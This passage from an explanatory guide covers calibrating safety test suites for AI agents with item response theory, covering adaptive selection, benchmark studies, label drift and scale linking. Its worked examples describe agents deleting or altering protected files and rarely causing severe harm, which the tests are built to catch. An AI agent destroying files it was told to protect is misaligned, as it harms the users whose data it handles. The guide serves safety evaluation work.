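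A developer can also check whether the pilot is big enough by simulating results from the fitted model, fitting the model again to those results, and seeing whether the new estimates match the original values. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses this recommended check and cites a warning that even 30 test-takers give poor estimates of item parameters.

### Item information and adaptive testing

Once a pilot has given tests a difficulty and a discrimination, a program can choose which ones a new agent should run. Under the two-parameter model, the information a test gives about an agent's ability is

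I = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the discrimination and P the chance of passing. It is highest, at a²/4, when the agent has an even chance. Information adds up across tests, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. With a discrimination of 1.5, getting the error down to 0.3 takes about 20 perfectly matched tests.

Here is one step with four invented folder tests. The program starts with an estimated ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for its uncertainty:

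| Test | a | b | Information at the start | If the agent fails C | If the agent passes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.49 | already run | already run |
| D | 1 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The program runs C first. If the agent deletes a protected file, the estimate drops to 0.67 and the next test is A. If the agent keeps the files safe, the estimate rises to 1.66 and the next test is D. The program runs B only if it runs out of better tests.

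In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this method on models during training. They also tried stopping the test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which took from about 20 to more than 80 questions. The method also mostly avoided mislabelled questions, since those tend to have low discrimination. In samples of 100 exam questions, it picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled ones, compared with 0.75 for random choice.

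### How much adaptive testing saves

On three safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, while using 97% to 99% fewer items than the full benchmark. The advantage shrank quickly as more items were used, and at 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

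Spagliardi and colleagues asked how many items it takes to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking of models:

| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with the same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
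| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing cut the number of items by at least 80% wherever it reached 0.90. Much of this reduction is due to redundancy in the benchmarks, though. On AIR-Bench 2024, 38 random items gave 0.93, a reduction of over 99% without IRT. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items were enough.

These figures also exclude calibration. AIR-Bench's item parameters were estimated from 467,000 responses from 82 models, so the method is worthwhile only if many more models will be tested. Agent runs cost far more than chat replies. Ge and colleagues report a cost of $350 to $500 for one agent's full run on SWE-bench Verified. They tried adaptive selection on that benchmark, starting from abilities estimated separately for the model and the harness. Before the agent had run any tasks, their estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten random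 tasks. By roughly 40 tasks, all the methods they compared did about equally well.

### Why a good ranking can miss rare, severe failures

If an agent passes a test 99% of the time, the test's information is 0.0099a². That is about a twenty-fifth of what an evenly matched test with the same discrimination gives, so the program will hardly ever choose it. The formula doesn't account for severity, so this is true even if the agent destroys the only copy of a contract in the 1% of runs it fails.

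Both safety studies discarded items on which the models differed little or not at all, which makes sense for ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded judgments of harm to a label of safe or unsafe, and they acknowledge that this loses information about severity.

*MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, shows that a smaller set of tests can preserve the ranking of models and still miss high-risk ones. One method chose a fifth of the tests by grouping those with similar agent runs. It kept the ranking almost intact (a rank correlation of 0.975) but missed half of the high-risk models. Another method, designed to preserve information about risk, had the same correlation and missed none. A developer can get some of this protection more simply by always keeping the most severe tests, regardless of how informative they are, and running them many times on every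 agent.

### How labels age

Suppose two folder tests have difficulties of 0 and 2. Agents with an ability of 0 delete a protected file in 50% of runs on the first test and 88% on the second. A later generation with an ability of 2 deletes it in 12% of runs on the first and 50% on the second. The tests keep their difficulties and their order, but the label "most agents fail this" no longer fits the second test. If the tests differ in discrimination, their order can change too.

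Newer agents aren't always safer. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 percentage points on average, and 19 of the 40 changes were for the worse. A developer therefore can't assume that tests labeled hard last year should be labeled medium this year.

A fit is also of little use for agents outside the range it was fitted on. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the fit can't rank them for a better model. In safety testing, the easiest tests matter too. If every pilot agent passed them, the results can't show which ones a more reckless agent would fail.

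Stable difficulty estimates within one pool of models are only weak evidence that the labels will hold for other models. When *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* left out one of its 12 models at a time, the new difficulties correlated with the old ones at about 0.97 or higher on average. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) found similar stability with nine models. But when it tested five models from other families on four kinds of behaviour, seven of the 20 abilities, one per model for each behaviour, fell outside the range of the original nine models.

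### Linking old and new scales

Because each new fit sets its own zero, a test's difficulty can fall from one year to the next merely because the agents are better. Shared tests make it possible to convert between the scales. In this invented example, three tests appear in both fits:

| Shared test | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
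| 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

The average difference is 1.5, so a new test with difficulty 0.3 on the new scale has difficulty 1.8 on the old one. With the two-parameter model, the scale's unit can change as well as its zero point, so the conversion is b_old = A·b_new + B. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) estimates A and B by matching the shared items' curves, assuming the shared items haven't changed overall.

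That assumption fails if the shared tests leak into training data. If test 3 had leaked and its difference were 4.4, the average would be 2.5, and every new test would look one unit harder than it is. Keeping the shared tests private and using many more than three both reduce the risk.

Wang and colleagues place both new models and new tests on the old scale. To place a new model, they fix the difficulties of the old tests and estimate only the model's ability. If that ability is out of range, a search program writes tests that the new model passes about half the time. The nine original models then run those tests, with their abilities held fixed, to place the tests on the scale. One new model was unusually strict about harmful requests. A short adaptive run estimated its ability at 4.91, while the highest of the original nine was 1.05. Using all the old tests lowered the estimate to 3.60,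 and adding 47 new ones lowered it to 3.28.

Old agents can serve as the link if they are still available with the same harness. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) relies on the same idea, since a model can take every part of a benchmark and a human examinee usually can't. Old agents also help detect changes in the verifier. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked human votes on 18 unchanged models and found that 17 seemed to get worse, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across the group. After a correction based on votes about other unchanged models, the average trend was 0.19 points. If a provider updates a judge model, a safety suite could show a similar false trend.

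### A plan for one suite

Suppose the folder suite has grown to 300 tests, ten from each of 30 templates. At about a dollar a run, a full calibration with twelve agents and five runs each would cost $18,000. A cheaper plan is:

1. Remove faulty tests and count the files, warnings and deadlines in the ones that remain.
2. Run a pilot on two tests per template, with the same twelve agents and five runs each. That is 3,600 runs.
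3. Fit one set of difficulties to task failures and another to unsafe failures. Train a predictor on the pilot tests, leaving out one template at a time to check it. If it ranks the left-out tests poorly, leave the other 240 tests unlabelled.
4. For each new agent, run up to 20 adaptively chosen pilot tests, plus the ten most severe tests 30 times each. If the agent causes severe harm in 1% of runs, those 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once.
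5. Every six months, run one private shared test per template on the new agents and on at least two old ones. Convert the new difficulties to the old scale and update the labels.

Each label should come with a short record. This one is for a test that counts as "hard" if its difficulty is above 1:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Label | hard to do safely |
| Kind of failure | deleted or altered a protected file |
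| Source of the label | pilot results, with 45 of 60 runs unsafe |
| Agents | twelve, with model versions, harnesses and settings |
| Date of the runs | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Uncertainty | difficulty 1.4, 95% interval 0.5 to 2.3 |

The interval extends below 1, so there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the test isn't hard by the developer's definition. The same test needs a second record for task failure, which may well have a different label. If a label comes from the predictor, its record should identify it as predicted and include the predictor's error on templates it wasn't trained on.

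Developers should report uncertainty even when they find no change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports how large a change in a model's behaviour a test could have missed when it finds none. If the shared folder tests show a shift of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, the developer should publish that the real shift could be as large as 0.7.
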